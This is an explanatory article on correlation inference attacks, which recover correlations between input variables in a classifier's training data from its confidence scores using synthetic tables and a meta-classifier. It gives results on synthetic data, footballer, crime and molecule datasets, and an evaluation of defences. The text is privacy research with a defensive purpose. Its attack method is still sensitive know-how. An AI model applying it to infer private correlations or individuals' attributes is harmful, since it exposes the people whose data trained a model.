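# Correlation inference attacks: what a trained model reveals about how its training variables relate

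## What the attacker wants to learn and what it already knows

A correlation inference attack is an attempt to learn from a trained machine learning model how strongly two input variables in its training data are correlated. Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2024) introduced the attack in *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* and showed that it often succeeds against two common kinds of model. Their attacker has none of the training records and uses summary statistics, knowledge of the training procedure, and the model's answers to queries.

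The work comes from the Computational Privacy Group at Imperial College London, which de Montjoye leads and which was renamed the AI Security and Privacy Lab in November 2025. The first preprint appeared in December 2021 as *Dataset correlation inference attacks against machine learning models*, and the word "dataset" was later dropped from the title. Guépin presented the attack in Paris on 14 June 2023 at *Privacy Research Day 2023*, a conference run by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Science Advances published the article on 10 July 2024. Creţu had by then left Imperial for EPFL in Lausanne, so the article lists EPFL as well as Imperial, the only institution on the preprint.

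### The table and the classifier

The slides for the Paris talk, Guépin, Creţu and de Montjoye (2023), *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning models*, include a small insurance table. Each row holds one customer's weight, cholesterol level and age, and the last column shows whether that customer should pay a premium. To automate the decision, an insurer trains a classifier on the table. An algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers match the last column as closely as possible. Given a new customer's details, the trained model returns confidence scores, which are its estimated probabilities for each answer, such as 0.83 for yes and 0.17 for no.

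X denotes the inputs and Y the output. The classifier is trained to estimate P(Y | X = x), the probability of each output given particular inputs. Whether heavier customers in the table also tend to be older is a fact about P(X), the distribution of the inputs, which the classifier is not trained to estimate. Creţu and colleagues describe two extremes: an ideal model that retains nothing from its data beyond P(Y | X = x), and a model that encodes the whole table and answers every query with the label of the closest record. Real models fall somewhere between. There is reason to expect some trace of P(X) in them, because training minimises the errors on a finite sample of inputs and outputs together, and the way the inputs cluster in that sample can affect the final parameters.

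The attack measures the relation between two inputs by their Pearson correlation, ρ(X1, X2), which is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the two variables rise together along a straight line. At −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises. At 0, they have no linear relation, though they may have a curved one.

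A one-way marginal is the distribution of a single variable, such as the share of customers below each age. Marginals do not determine how variables correlate. Shuffling the age column of the insurance table leaves every marginal unchanged but nearly eliminates any correlation between age and weight. An organisation can therefore publish the marginals of its data without revealing the correlations.

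### Membership, attributes and properties

Researchers had already developed several kinds of inference attack on trained models. In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a given record was in the training data. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, give the example of a model trained on diabetes patients, where learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that they have diabetes. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and wants to infer a missing value, such as Bob's cholesterol from his weight, age and insurance payments.

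Property inference concerns the training data as a whole. For example, an attacker might want to know what proportion of the faces used to train a smile detector belonged to women. Suri and Evans call this distribution inference, and note that some authors have confusingly also called it attribute inference. Correlation inference is closest to this family of attacks, because a correlation describes a whole table rather than any particular row.

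### Why a correlation might be sensitive

The main example in Creţu and colleagues is a model built only to score patients for depression. If the model reveals that living in the inner city is correlated with illegal drug use in its training data, someone could use this information to target patients who live there. Another example is a model that controls highway signals, trained on data from vehicles in one area. If a local insurer learns from the model that darker cars in that data have more accidents, it could charge owners of dark cars in the area higher premiums, including owners whose cars contributed no data.

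In the article's remaining case, the "attacker" is an auditor checking a developer's claim to have trained a model on representative data. Age and income have the right marginal distributions, but in the training table income rises with age far more steeply than it should, so the auditor needs the correlation to detect the fault.

A later version of the preprint, Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2021), *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, adds the example of an alcohol rehabilitation clinic that uses a model to prioritise admissions. Correlations combined with marginals would let an outsider build a fairly detailed profile of the people registered there. All of these cases are hypothetical and illustrate why someone might care about a leak. The experiments test whether leaks occur, using real tables about footballers, crime in communities, and molecules. Whether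 a leak would count as a privacy breach is a separate question, though correlations can also help an attacker who is after one person's data. For example, someone who learns from the model how cholesterol varies with weight and age can guess Bob's data more accurately.

### The threat model

The model under attack, called the target model, is a binary classifier. Its training table has n continuous variables, made up of n − 1 inputs and one output, Y. The classifier predicts whether Y exceeds a threshold, such as its average or median. For the footballers, Y is a player's price, and the classifier predicts whether it is above average. Creţu and colleagues tested logistic regression (LR), which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network.

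The attacker wants to learn ρ(X1, X2), the target correlation, and already knows the one-way marginal of every variable, including Y. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that research papers usually publish marginals and that laws such as the European Union's AI Act would require their release. The document it cites for the Act is a 2020 European Commission white paper, which predates the Act. Exact marginals matter little, since the attack still worked, with some loss of accuracy, when it was given only coarse ones.

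The attacker also knows some of the n(n − 1)/2 correlations between the table's n variables. How many it knows depends on the scenario.

| Scenario | Correlations the attacker knows | Unknown when n = 4 | Unknown when n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | ρ(X1, Y) and ρ(X2, Y) only | 4 of 6 | 43 of 45 |
| S2 (default) | ρ(Xi, Y) for every input Xi | 3 of 6 | 36 of 45 |
| S3 | All except ρ(X1, X2) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 45 |

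With n = 3 the scenarios are the same, because there are only three correlations and the attacker knows two of them. S3 is a deliberate worst case. S1 gives the attacker as little as possible, so that its success depends more on what the model leaks.

The argument for making S2 the default is that the link between inputs and output is hardly secret when the model exists to predict one from the other. An attacker could also estimate these correlations from the model itself by drawing made-up records from the marginals, having the model label them, and computing the correlations on the result. With 100 queries to LR models trained on the football data, the average error was 0.214, against 0.584 for random guessing. An error of 0.214 is still large on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is not surprising, since the made-up inputs vary independently of one another, unlike real ones, and the model returns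 a yes or no in place of Y. The main experiments give the attacker the true correlations.

The attacker has black-box access to the target model, which means they can submit inputs of their choice and see the confidence scores it returns. White-box access would also let them see the model's parameters, or weights. The attacker knows the architecture and the training details, such as the number of passes over the data, and can therefore train similar models from scratch. They do not know the random seed, the number that determines an MLP's starting weights, and they have no real records from the training table or any similar source.

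The attacker generates many synthetic tables that match the marginals and correlations it knows but vary in the target correlation, and trains a model on each. It then sends the same set of synthetic queries to all these models and records their confidence scores. Because the attacker made the tables, it knows the target correlation in each one and can train another classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict that correlation from the scores. Finally, it sends the same queries to the target model and passes the scores to the meta-classifier. Creţu and colleagues call this the model-based attack.

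### What earlier attacks assumed

The meta-classifier is older than this work. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, built training sets with and without a chosen property, trained a classifier on each, and then trained a meta-classifier to tell the two groups of classifiers apart. It could infer, for example, the accent of the speakers whose recordings were used to train a speech recogniser. The attack was white-box, as they assumed a competitor could extract the whole classifier from a product on sale. They wanted to learn trade secrets and wrote that they were not interested in privacy leaks.

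*Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) extended the attack to neural networks, again using the parameters and architecture. This was difficult because reordering the neurons within a layer scrambles the list of weights without changing what the network computes. In a related conference paper by Ganju and others, as Creţu and colleagues describe it, the attacker chose between two set proportions, such as 23% or 37% older faces in the training data. Creţu and colleagues credit the first black-box version to Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, whose attacker saw only output probabilities but obtained them by querying the model with real records from the same distribution as the training data.

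Suri and Evans then gave a formal definition in the form of a game. The attacker and the trainer both know an underlying distribution, and the attacker specifies two altered versions of it. For a spam filter, for example, 80% of the emails might have a negative tone in one version and 50% in the other. The trainer picks a version at random, samples a dataset from it, trains a model on that dataset and gives the model to the attacker, who must say which version was used. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the probability of naming a version when it was used and the probability of naming that same version when the other was used, so random guessing gives an advantage of zero.

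The two versions in this game can differ in a correlation, so the goal of correlation inference fits the definition reasonably well, but the attacker starts with different knowledge. Suri and Evans represent knowledge of the underlying distribution by a sample from it, separate from the training set. In correlation inference, an attacker with such a sample could compute ρ(X1, X2) without the model, or at least approximate it. Creţu and colleagues therefore give the attacker the marginals and the known correlations instead of real records. Their attacker knows less overall, because a sample would yield estimates of all these figures and of the target too. But the few figures it has are exact, and it is unclear how often a real adversary would have them.

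Creţu and colleagues also stress that their attack covers the whole range of possible values. Earlier attacks mostly distinguished between two values, though Suri and Evans had already run some that estimated a proportion directly.

### Scoring a guess

The attack predicts which of three equal-width bins contains the target correlation, rather than its exact value: negative (from −1 up to −1/3), low (from −1/3 up to 1/3) or positive (1/3 and above). A random guess is right 33.3% of the time. The bins make the results easy to read but somewhat coarse, since correlations of 0.35 and 0.95 fall in the same bin while 0.32 and 0.34 fall in different ones. Some experiments use five bins, which lowers the chance level to 20%.

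Random guessing is too weak a baseline, because the correlations the attacker already knows limit the values the unknown one can take. If weight and age both have correlations close to 1 with the output, they must also be positively correlated with each other, and the attacker can work this out without the model. Creţu and colleagues use this reasoning in a baseline they call the model-less attack, which computes the range of values still possible for the target correlation and picks the bin that covers most of it. On synthetic tables with two inputs, the model-less attack is right 56.0% of the time on average, compared with 95.6% for the attacker who can also query an LR model.

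## Synthetic data: what the model adds to the attacker's knowledge

The model-less attack relies on a constraint on correlation matrices, which contain the correlation between every pair of variables and have 1s on the diagonal. A correlation matrix must be positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of the variables can have a negative variance. Matrices filled in at random often violate this constraint. Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit (2012), in *Generating Correlation Matrices Based on the Boundaries of Their Coefficients*, found that about 62% of random matrices were valid for three variables, 18% for four and 0.1% for six. They found no valid matrices in a million attempts for eight variables.

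Let r1 be ρ(X1, Y), r2 be ρ(X2, Y) and ρ be the target correlation. With three variables, the rule reduces to (ρ − r1r2)² ≤ (1 − r1²)(1 − r2²), so the target must lie in the range

r1r2 ± √(1 − r1²) √(1 − r2²).

Suppose that r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.3. Their product is 0.18 and the square roots multiply to about 0.76, so the target lies between about −0.58 and 0.94. That range contains all of the low bin, most of the positive bin and a small part of the negative one, so the attacker guesses "low". If every value in the range is equally likely, this guess is right about 44% of the time. When r1 and r2 are both 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1 and the target is certainly positive. The attacker can also be certain when one known correlation is near 0 and the other is near 1. For example, correlations of 0 and 0.95 give a range of −0.31 to 0.31, which is entirely in the low bin.

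### From correlation matrices to a meta-classifier

The model-based attack needs thousands of valid matrices that contain the known correlations and cover the possible values of the unknown ones. Random grids are rarely valid, so Creţu and colleagues adapted a method from Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit that fills in a matrix one entry at a time. The attacker first sets the entries for Y to the known correlations, which works because these entries can take any values between −1 and 1. For each remaining entry, the attacker works out the range that the earlier entries allow and draws a value uniformly from it. The attacker draws the target correlation first, because each draw narrows the ranges of later entries and pushes their values towards the middle. In S3, where only the target is unknown, a variant of the method fills it in last.

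The attacker then generates a table from each matrix with a Gaussian copula, a method for producing data with chosen marginals and correlations. To generate a row, the attacker draws values from a multivariate normal distribution with the correlations in the matrix, then replaces each value with the one at the same percentile of the variable's own marginal. If the value drawn for age is one standard deviation above the mean, it is at the 84th percentile and becomes the age that 84% of customers are below. The columns stay correlated, but the replacement can slightly change their Pearson correlations. The attacker corrects for this by adjusting the matrix until the generated tables match the known correlations to within about 0.01. The synthetic experiments use standard normal marginals, so they need no correction.

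The attacker trains a model on each of these tables. In the preprint by Creţu and colleagues, the attacker uses 5,000 tables when n is 3 to 5 and 10,000 when n is 6 to 10, each with 1,000 rows.

The attacker queries each model on 100 more synthetic rows. The two confidence scores for each row sum to 1, so one of them is enough, and the meta-classifier receives 100 numbers per model. The meta-classifier is the same type of model as the target, either an LR or an MLP.

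### Two inputs

For n = 3, Creţu and colleagues divided the possible pairs of r1 and r2 into a 200 by 200 grid. They generated 1,500 tables in each cell, drawing the target correlation uniformly from its possible range, and trained a model on every table. Running the full attack on each model separately would have taken too much computation, so they trained one meta-classifier per cell and tested it on held-out models.

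Averaged over this grid, the model-less attack was right 56.0% of the time and the attack on LR 95.6%. The attack on MLPs was right 82.3% of the time. These conditions favour the attacker because the same generator, a Gaussian copula, produces both the target tables and the attacker's own. Real data may not resemble its output.

The attack's accuracy against LR was above 90% except in a cross-shaped region around the point where both known correlations are zero. At the centre of that region, where r1 and r2 were both within 0.02 of zero, accuracy fell to 47.2%. The low-accuracy centre was larger for MLPs, with accuracy averaging 48.1% where both correlations were within 0.1 of zero. Almost any target correlation is possible there, so a guess without the model can do little better than chance (33.3%). Even a model whose inputs are useless for predicting Y therefore leaks something about how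 those inputs relate to each other.

### Why logistic regression leaks

Creţu and colleagues do not derive the leak mathematically, but when the data are normally distributed, most of it follows from a known property of LR. Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems*, prove that if the inputs are Gaussian, the ideal LR weights are proportional to those from ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear equation to data. This holds whatever the distribution of the output. With two inputs measured in standard deviations, the least-squares weights are proportional to

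(r1 − ρr2, r2 − ρr1).

Converting Y to a yes-or-no variable reduces both of its correlations by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio of the weights. Suppose X1 is cholesterol and X2 is age, again with r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.3.

| Target correlation ρ | Cholesterol: r1 − ρr2 | Age: r2 − ρr1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | undefined |
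| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.18 | −2 |

At ρ = 0.5, age's correlation with Y is exactly what its link to cholesterol would produce (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). Age adds nothing to the prediction, so its weight is zero. At ρ = 0.8, that link alone would produce a correlation of 0.48, so age gets a negative weight to compensate.

An attacker who knows r1 and r2 can reverse the calculation. If the ratio of the weights is k, then ρ = (kr2 − r1)/(kr1 − r2), so k = −2 gives ρ = 0.8. Black-box access is enough, because an LR with two inputs has three parameters, and the exact confidence scores on three well-chosen queries determine them. Consistent with this, an attack on LR in the preprint by Creţu and colleagues was right 95.1% of the time using the weights and about as often using confidence scores.

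When r1 = r2, the ratio is always 1 and so gives no information about the target, but the size of the weights still does. If both known correlations are 0.5, the inputs together account for 50% of the variance in Y when they are uncorrelated but only 28% when ρ = 0.8, so the model should be more confident in the first case. When both known correlations are small, the inputs explain little in either case and this signal is weak. This may help explain the arms of the cross, which Creţu and colleagues describe as the region where r1 and r2 are small and roughly equal. They attribute the arms to the target's possible range being widest there.

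An ideal predictor, one that retains nothing from its data beyond P(Y | X = x), would have weights in exactly the proportions derived above. Anyone who also knew r1 and r2 could calculate the target correlation from those weights, unless r1 and r2 were both zero. For data like these, better training therefore doesn't prevent the leak, because the more accurately a model estimates P(Y | X = x), the more accurately the attacker can infer the correlation.

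Creţu and colleagues instead attribute the leak to training on a finite sample of inputs and outputs together, and they leave open whether models must leak to learn. Leaking appears unavoidable in the Gaussian case when r1 and r2 are known and not both zero, at least for a model that uses both inputs as well as possible.

Their explanation is still needed at the centre of the cross, where both ideal weights are zero and give the attacker no information. A model trained on 1,000 rows will not have weights of exactly zero. The errors in its two weights tend to have opposite signs if the inputs are positively correlated and the same sign if they are negatively correlated. The errors also grow as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. The attacker sees only one such pair of errors, which would explain an accuracy well above chance but far below 95%.

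### Ideal models and causal models

Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, draw a similar distinction for property inference in general. They identify three sources of leakage: the relation between inputs and output that the model is meant to learn, a model whose built-in assumptions do not fit the data, and a finite training set. They write that the first is arguably the worst because a perfect model leaks the most.

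They tested this on small neural networks by stopping training at different points. When the candidate training distributions differed in how the output depended on the inputs, networks that fitted the data better were easier to attack. When only the distribution of the inputs differed, and the attacker had to estimate a continuous property of it, a better fit made the attack less accurate. Correlation inference mostly belongs with the first case, because changing ρ while r1 and r2 stay fixed changes the best way to predict Y, though the centre of the cross is closer to the leak from finite data.

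Hartmann and colleagues propose causal learning as a partial defence. It aims to use only the inputs that cause the output, whereas an ordinary, or associational, model uses any input that helps predict it. In their experiment, X1 caused Y and Y caused X2, and the attacker wanted to know whether one of four parties had contributed data. The parties' data differed only in how closely X2 followed Y. The attack was much less accurate against a model restricted to X1 than against one that used both inputs. It still did better than chance, which they attribute to the finite training data. The restricted model also predicted less accurately on new data from the training distribution.

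This protection would only partly carry over to correlation inference. A model restricted to X1 has no weight for X2, so it could not reveal ρ(X1, X2) in the way described above. But if both inputs cause Y, a causal model must use both. Its weights would be the same whatever the correlation between the inputs, so they would not reveal it on their own, but the attacker also knows r1 and r2. In a linear model with standardised variables and weights w1 and w2, r1 = w1 + ρw2, so weights of 1 and −0.5 and r1 = 0.6 imply ρ = 0.8.

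All of this depends on simple data. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, notes that the theoretical examples in Hartmann and colleagues assume linear regression, although their experiments extend to neural networks. The weight formula above is exact only for Gaussian inputs. Erdogdu and colleagues show that it holds approximately for a wider class of distributions, but the error shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so their result offers little assurance for a model with two or three inputs.

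### More variables

Creţu and colleagues then increased n from 3 to 10, with 1,000 target models for each value of n. In S2, where the attacker knows every input's correlation with Y, the attack on LR became steadily less accurate.

| n | Input weights in the LR | Unknown correlations | Accuracy against LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 84.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 78.4% |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 70.4% |
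| 10 | 9 | 36 | 58.2% |

The model-less attack stayed at about 49% throughout, so access to the model added 47 percentage points at n = 3 but only 9 at n = 10. (The model-less figure is lower than the 56.0% on the grid, probably because these targets were spread evenly from −1 to 1, which makes extreme values more common.) Creţu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of unknown correlations and the smaller effect of any two inputs on the prediction. The weight formula also suggests a decline, because with ten variables, nine weights cannot determine 36 unknown correlations, and many different matrices would produce the same model.

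The attack was more accurate for inputs that mattered more to the prediction. At n = 6, accuracy was 90.6% when at least one of the two target inputs had a correlation with Y of 0.8 or more in absolute value, and 62.7% when neither exceeded 0.2.

The S1 attacker, who knows only r1 and r2, did slightly worse than the S2 attacker, scoring 63.4% at n = 6 and 55.5% at n = 10. The article also reports a gap between S1 and S2 at n = 3, but this appears to be a mistake, since the two scenarios are identical with three variables.

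In S3, the model-based attack improved as n grew, reaching 99.5% against LR at n = 6 and 99.9% at n = 10. The model contributes almost nothing to the last figure, because by n = 10 the other 44 correlations already restrict the target very tightly. The model-less attack also improved with n, and the model-based attack beat it only up to n = 8.

### Neural networks and the training seed

MLPs leaked less than LR on the three-variable grid, even though the MLP had 292 parameters and the LR only three. Creţu and colleagues think the reason is local minima, which are parameter settings that no small change can improve, though better settings may exist elsewhere. LR has a single best solution, so models trained on similar tables end up close together. An MLP can settle in one of many local minima, depending partly on its starting weights, so the attacker's models may behave differently from the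 target model even when their training data are similar. The gap closed as variables were added, and from n = 6 the attack was about equally accurate against both. The researchers suggest that training has fewer local minima when more inputs help to predict Y.

White-box attacks give some support to this explanation. In the preprint by Creţu and colleagues, an attacker who did not know the seed reached 55.0% accuracy using the MLP's raw weights, no better than the model-less attack. One difficulty, known from earlier white-box attacks, is that the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Sorting them by the sum of their weights raised accuracy to 65.5%, still well below the 82.3% from confidence scores alone. Combining the sorted weights with the scores did not improve on that 82.3%.

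The results changed sharply when the attacker knew the seed and could start every model from the same weights as the target model. The attack on raw weights was right 94.5% of the time at n = 3, 88.4% at n = 6 and 78.3% at n = 10. From n = 4 onwards it was more accurate than the attack on LR, by 20 percentage points at n = 10. When two networks start from the same weights, neurons in the same position probably play similar roles, so the meta-classifier can compare them directly. Sorting the neurons now reduced accuracy, presumably because it disturbed this alignment.

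Knowing the seed, however, improved the black-box attack by at most 4.6 points, so local minima are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap of about 13 points between LR and MLPs at n = 3. Different starting weights can explain only part of that gap, although networks that start from the same weights may still reach different minima when their training tables differ. A developer who publishes a network's weights together with the seed would reveal considerably more than the main, black-box results suggest.

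## Three real datasets and the defences that were tried

In the synthetic experiments, the same generator produced the target tables and the attacker's own. To test whether the attack depends on that match, Creţu and colleagues also ran it on models trained on three real tables, while the attacker still generated tables with a Gaussian copula.

### Footballers, communities and molecules

Fifa19 has 18,207 rows, each describing a footballer in the video game FIFA 19. The output is the player's price, and the models predict whether it is above the median. In their preprint, Creţu and colleagues report dropping columns that give the price away, such as wages, along with categorical columns, duplicate columns and players with missing values. This left 15,917 players and 53 inputs.

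Communities and Crime covers 2,215 communities in the United States. The models predict whether a community had at least one murder, using inputs drawn from 101 columns that do not record crime. Each row of Musk describes one shape, or conformation, that a molecule can take, and the models predict whether experts classed the molecule as a musk. Most of the 6,598 rows describe non-musks, so the researchers cut the table to 2,034 rows with equal numbers of musks and non-musks.

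Each target model used only three of the available inputs, which made n = 4 with the output. In each of ten runs per dataset, the researchers drew 100 random sets of three inputs and attacked a model trained on each set. All the models had about 2,000 training rows, because the researchers sampled 2,000 players at random from Fifa19 and used every row of the other two tables. The results therefore concern very small models. A real model of footballers' prices could easily use more than three inputs, and on synthetic data the attack on LR became less accurate as inputs were added.

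### Matching marginals that are not normal

Real variables are rarely normally distributed, which complicates the attacker's preparations. In the Musk dataset, for example, the output Y has only two values. If an input is normal and the attacker sets its correlation with Y to 0.40 in the copula's matrix, the correlation in the generated tables will be only about 0.32, because reducing Y to yes or no weakens the correlation.

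The attacker corrects this by trial and error. They generate 100 tables, average the correlations with Y, and compare the averages with the known values. They then move each entry in the matrix by half of its shortfall. They repeat this until the largest error is below 0.01 or they have done ten rounds. In this example, five corrections raise the entry to about 0.49, which brings the correlation in the tables to about 0.39. The target correlation needs no correction, because the attacker measures it in each finished table and uses the measured value to train the meta-classifier.

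### Results with three and five bins

| Bins | Dataset | Model-less | Attack on LR | Attack on MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fifa19 | 60.2% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| 3 | Communities and Crime | 73.6% | 86.0% | 75.6% |
| 3 | Musk | 67.8% | 82.0% | 56.3% |
| 5 | Fifa19 | 29.4% | 79.1% | 61.2% |
| 5 | Communities and Crime | 27.6% | 70.6% | 56.0% |
| 5 | Musk | 28.7% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

With three bins, the attack on LR beats the model-less attack on every dataset, by 31 percentage points on Fifa19 and by 12 to 14 on the other two. Its accuracy is close to the 84.9% it reached on synthetic tables of the same size. This second comparison is loose because the real target correlations are not spread evenly from −1 to 1, but copula-generated data seems similar enough to real data for this purpose.

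The three-bin results for MLPs are much weaker. On Communities and Crime, the attack beats the baseline by only two points, which could easily be chance, since the standard deviations across the ten runs are 4.0 points for the attack and 2.7 for the baseline. On Musk, the attack does 11.5 points worse than a guess made without the model.

Creţu and colleagues argue that the model-less baseline has an artificial advantage here. Correlations in real tables tend to be close to zero, and when the known ones are small, they hardly restrict the target. If the target could lie anywhere from −0.99 to 0.99, that range covers all of the low bin and almost all of the other two. The baseline therefore guesses "low" by a tiny margin, and it is usually right because most targets are low. The researchers considered balancing the test cases across the bins but chose to report results for five bins as well.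 With five bins, the attack that uses the model beats the baseline by 13 to 50 points on every dataset and against both kinds of model.

These margins are partly due to how the baseline breaks ties. In the appendix to their preprint, Creţu and colleagues specify that when the possible range covers at least one whole bin, the attacker picks at random among the bins that are fully covered. With three bins and a range of −0.99 to 0.99, only the low bin, around zero, is fully covered, so the attacker always picks it, which helps when the targets cluster around zero. With five bins, the three middle ones are fully covered, so the guess can be right at most about a third of the time, however strongly the targets cluster around zero. The reported 27.6% to 29.4% fits this explanation.

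A fairer baseline would always guess the middle bin, from −0.2 to 0.2. The results table doesn't include one, but its accuracy can be roughly estimated from the three-bin figures. If the model-less attack nearly always guessed "low", its accuracy is about the share of targets between −1/3 and 1/3. The middle of the five bins covers 60% of that interval. If targets are spread evenly within the interval, always guessing the middle bin would be right about 36% of the time on Fifa19, 44% on Communities and Crime and 41% on Musk, and more often if they cluster near zero. The attack on LR would still beat this baseline by a wide margin on all three datasets. The attack on MLPs would keep a clear lead on Fifa19 and a smaller one on Communities and Crime, but its 41.7% on Musk would be no better than the constant guess.

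The researchers assume an attacker who does not know that real correlations cluster near zero, and they train the meta-classifier on tables whose target correlations are spread evenly over the possible range. An attacker who expected low correlations could train the meta-classifier on a more realistic mix, which should make it predict "low" whenever the model's outputs are uninformative. The poor result on Musk therefore does not prove that those MLPs leak nothing. But the evidence that MLPs leak on real data comes mainly from Fifa19, while all three datasets show leakage from LR.

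### Weaker attackers

An attacker who does not know the inputs' correlations with Y can estimate them by having the model label made-up records. On Fifa19, making more than 100 queries barely improved the estimates. Creţu and colleagues report the error of these estimates but not the accuracy of an attack that relies on them, and there is reason to expect that accuracy to be poor.

The attacker draws the made-up inputs independently, so the estimated correlations can be wrong. When such inputs are Gaussian, their correlations with an LR's answers are proportional to the model's weights. In the earlier example, cholesterol and age have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with Y and 0.8 with each other, so the ratio of the weights is −2. If the model answers yes half the time, the estimates will be about 0.71 for cholesterol and −0.36 for age. Entering them in the formula for ρ gives a target correlation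 of 0 instead of 0.8. The formula would give 0 whatever the true correlation was, because the estimates describe a population in which the inputs are unrelated. More queries would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error. At least in this simple case, the attacker needs another source for the known correlations, such as a published study.

The assumption about marginals matters less. In the main experiments, the attacker knows what share of players falls in each of 100 equal intervals of every variable. When the researchers reduced this to five intervals, the attack's accuracy against LR on Fifa19 fell from 91.2% to 82.9%, still far above the baseline's 60.2%.

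### Fewer queries and less detailed answers

Creţu and colleagues tested three defences, all on synthetic data. One limits the number of queries, as a company that sells access to a model might do. Another returns only the predicted label, without a confidence score. The model-less attack is right 49.6% of the time in these tests.

| n | Full attack on LR | One query only | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
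| 3 | 96.0% | 79.1% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 62.2% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 59.0% | 71.9% |

Even one query helps the attacker. Five queries were enough for nearly full accuracy at n = 3, but the attack needed 50 at n = 4 and 100 at n = 5. The larger numbers probably reflect the meta-classifier's inefficiency, because an attacker who solved for the LR's weights directly would in principle need only n well-chosen queries, one for each parameter. A query limit low enough to stop the attack would make the service nearly useless to honest customers.

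Returning only labels lowers the attacker's score by five to eight points. Labels still show which side of the model's decision boundary each query falls on. With two inputs, that boundary is a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights, which is the attacker's main clue. Labels hide the size of the weights, but this is usually less important. The pattern was much the same for MLPs.

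### Differential privacy

The third defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. For any two tables that differ in one record, the probability of obtaining a given model can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. Creţu and colleagues trained LR models with different values of ε, using objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises.

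When ε was large, the models were accurate but leaked information. Lowering ε reduced both the leakage and the accuracy. When ε was small enough that the attack did no better than an attack that didn't use the model, the models were too inaccurate to be useful.

The researchers expected this, since differential privacy is not designed to hide facts about a whole table. Suppose an organisation has a table of 1,000 records and wants to publish the correlation between weight and age under differential privacy. If both variables are standardised using known means and standard deviations, the correlation is the average product of the two values. Capping the values at three standard deviations keeps each product between −9 and 9, so replacing one record changes the average by at most 0.018. Adding random noise of roughly that size satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1. The published figure would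 still almost always reveal which of the three bins the correlation was in, because each bin is 0.67 wide. Since the organisation can publish the correlation almost exactly and still satisfy differential privacy, the same guarantee cannot be expected to stop a model from revealing it.

Noise could still have helped by accident, by making the weights less precise. But in LR the same weights produce the predictions and reveal the correlation, so it is hard to hide the correlation without making the predictions less accurate. Suri and Evans make the more general point that distribution inference is hard to distinguish from the purpose of statistical learning, which is to capture the statistical properties of a distribution.

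Naidu found the same weakness in another form of differential privacy, where the secret was instead the make-up of the training data. The target models were small neural networks trained only on men's data to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on men and on women differed by 14.3 percentage points, and an attacker could use this gap to infer the make-up of the training data. Naidu then trained models with DP-SGD, which clips each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. The gap was still 13.2 points at ε = 1 and 13.8 at ε = 5, so it revealed the make-up almost as clearly as before.

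### Fairness fine-tuning

Naidu proposes training the model further on people from the missing group, mixed with some of the original records, while penalising unequal treatment. The penalty is based on equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires people with the same true label to be equally likely to get a positive prediction regardless of group. After this fine-tuning, the gap on the income data fell from 14.3 to 2.5 points for sex and from 15.3 to 3.7 for race. Naidu treats a gap below 10 points as undetectable. On records of criminal defendants, the gap was already small and rose slightly, from 2.0 to 3.4. The fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on the original group by about four points in the test on sex and nearly nine in the test on race.

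Most of the improvement seems to come from the added data. When Naidu removed the fairness penalty but kept the rest of the procedure, the gap between men and women still fell to 4.2 points. By then the model had been trained on both sexes, so the defence had largely changed the fact the attacker wanted to learn instead of concealing it. Naidu replies that only the penalty comes with a guarantee, a theorem that the attacker's advantage cannot exceed the remaining violation of equalized odds. But the proof compares how often one model gives positive answers in two groups, whereas the attacker in Suri and Evans's game must distinguish models trained on different data. The theorem therefore covers one simple test, not attackers in general. Naidu did not test the defence against a meta-classifier, which correlation inference depends on.

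The experiments did not test correlations between inputs either, and the method does not transfer easily because it needs two groups whose error rates the trainer can equalise. Tables that differ in a correlation can have identical marginals, so there is no missing group to add. A fairness penalty would still change the model's weights and could mislead an attacker who did not know about it. But the attacker in Creţu and colleagues knows the training procedure and could apply the same penalty to their own models. The trainer would also have to know in advance which correlation to protect, and the 53 inputs in Fifa19 form 1,378 pairs.

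## From correlations to individual records and privacy audits

Creţu and colleagues also built an attribute inference attack that uses the extracted correlations, and tested it on the footballers in Fifa19. The attacker knows whether a player's price is above the median and every input in the player's record except one, X1. As in the default scenario, the attacker also knows the marginals and each input's correlation with the price.

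The attacker first runs the correlation inference attack on each of the three pairs of inputs, which assigns each pair to the negative, low or positive bin. The attacker then generates synthetic tables that match the known correlations, discards any table whose other correlations fall outside the inferred bins, and pools the rows of the remaining tables. Finally, the attacker searches this pool for synthetic players who have the same price label as the target and similar values for the known inputs, and averages those players' values of X1.

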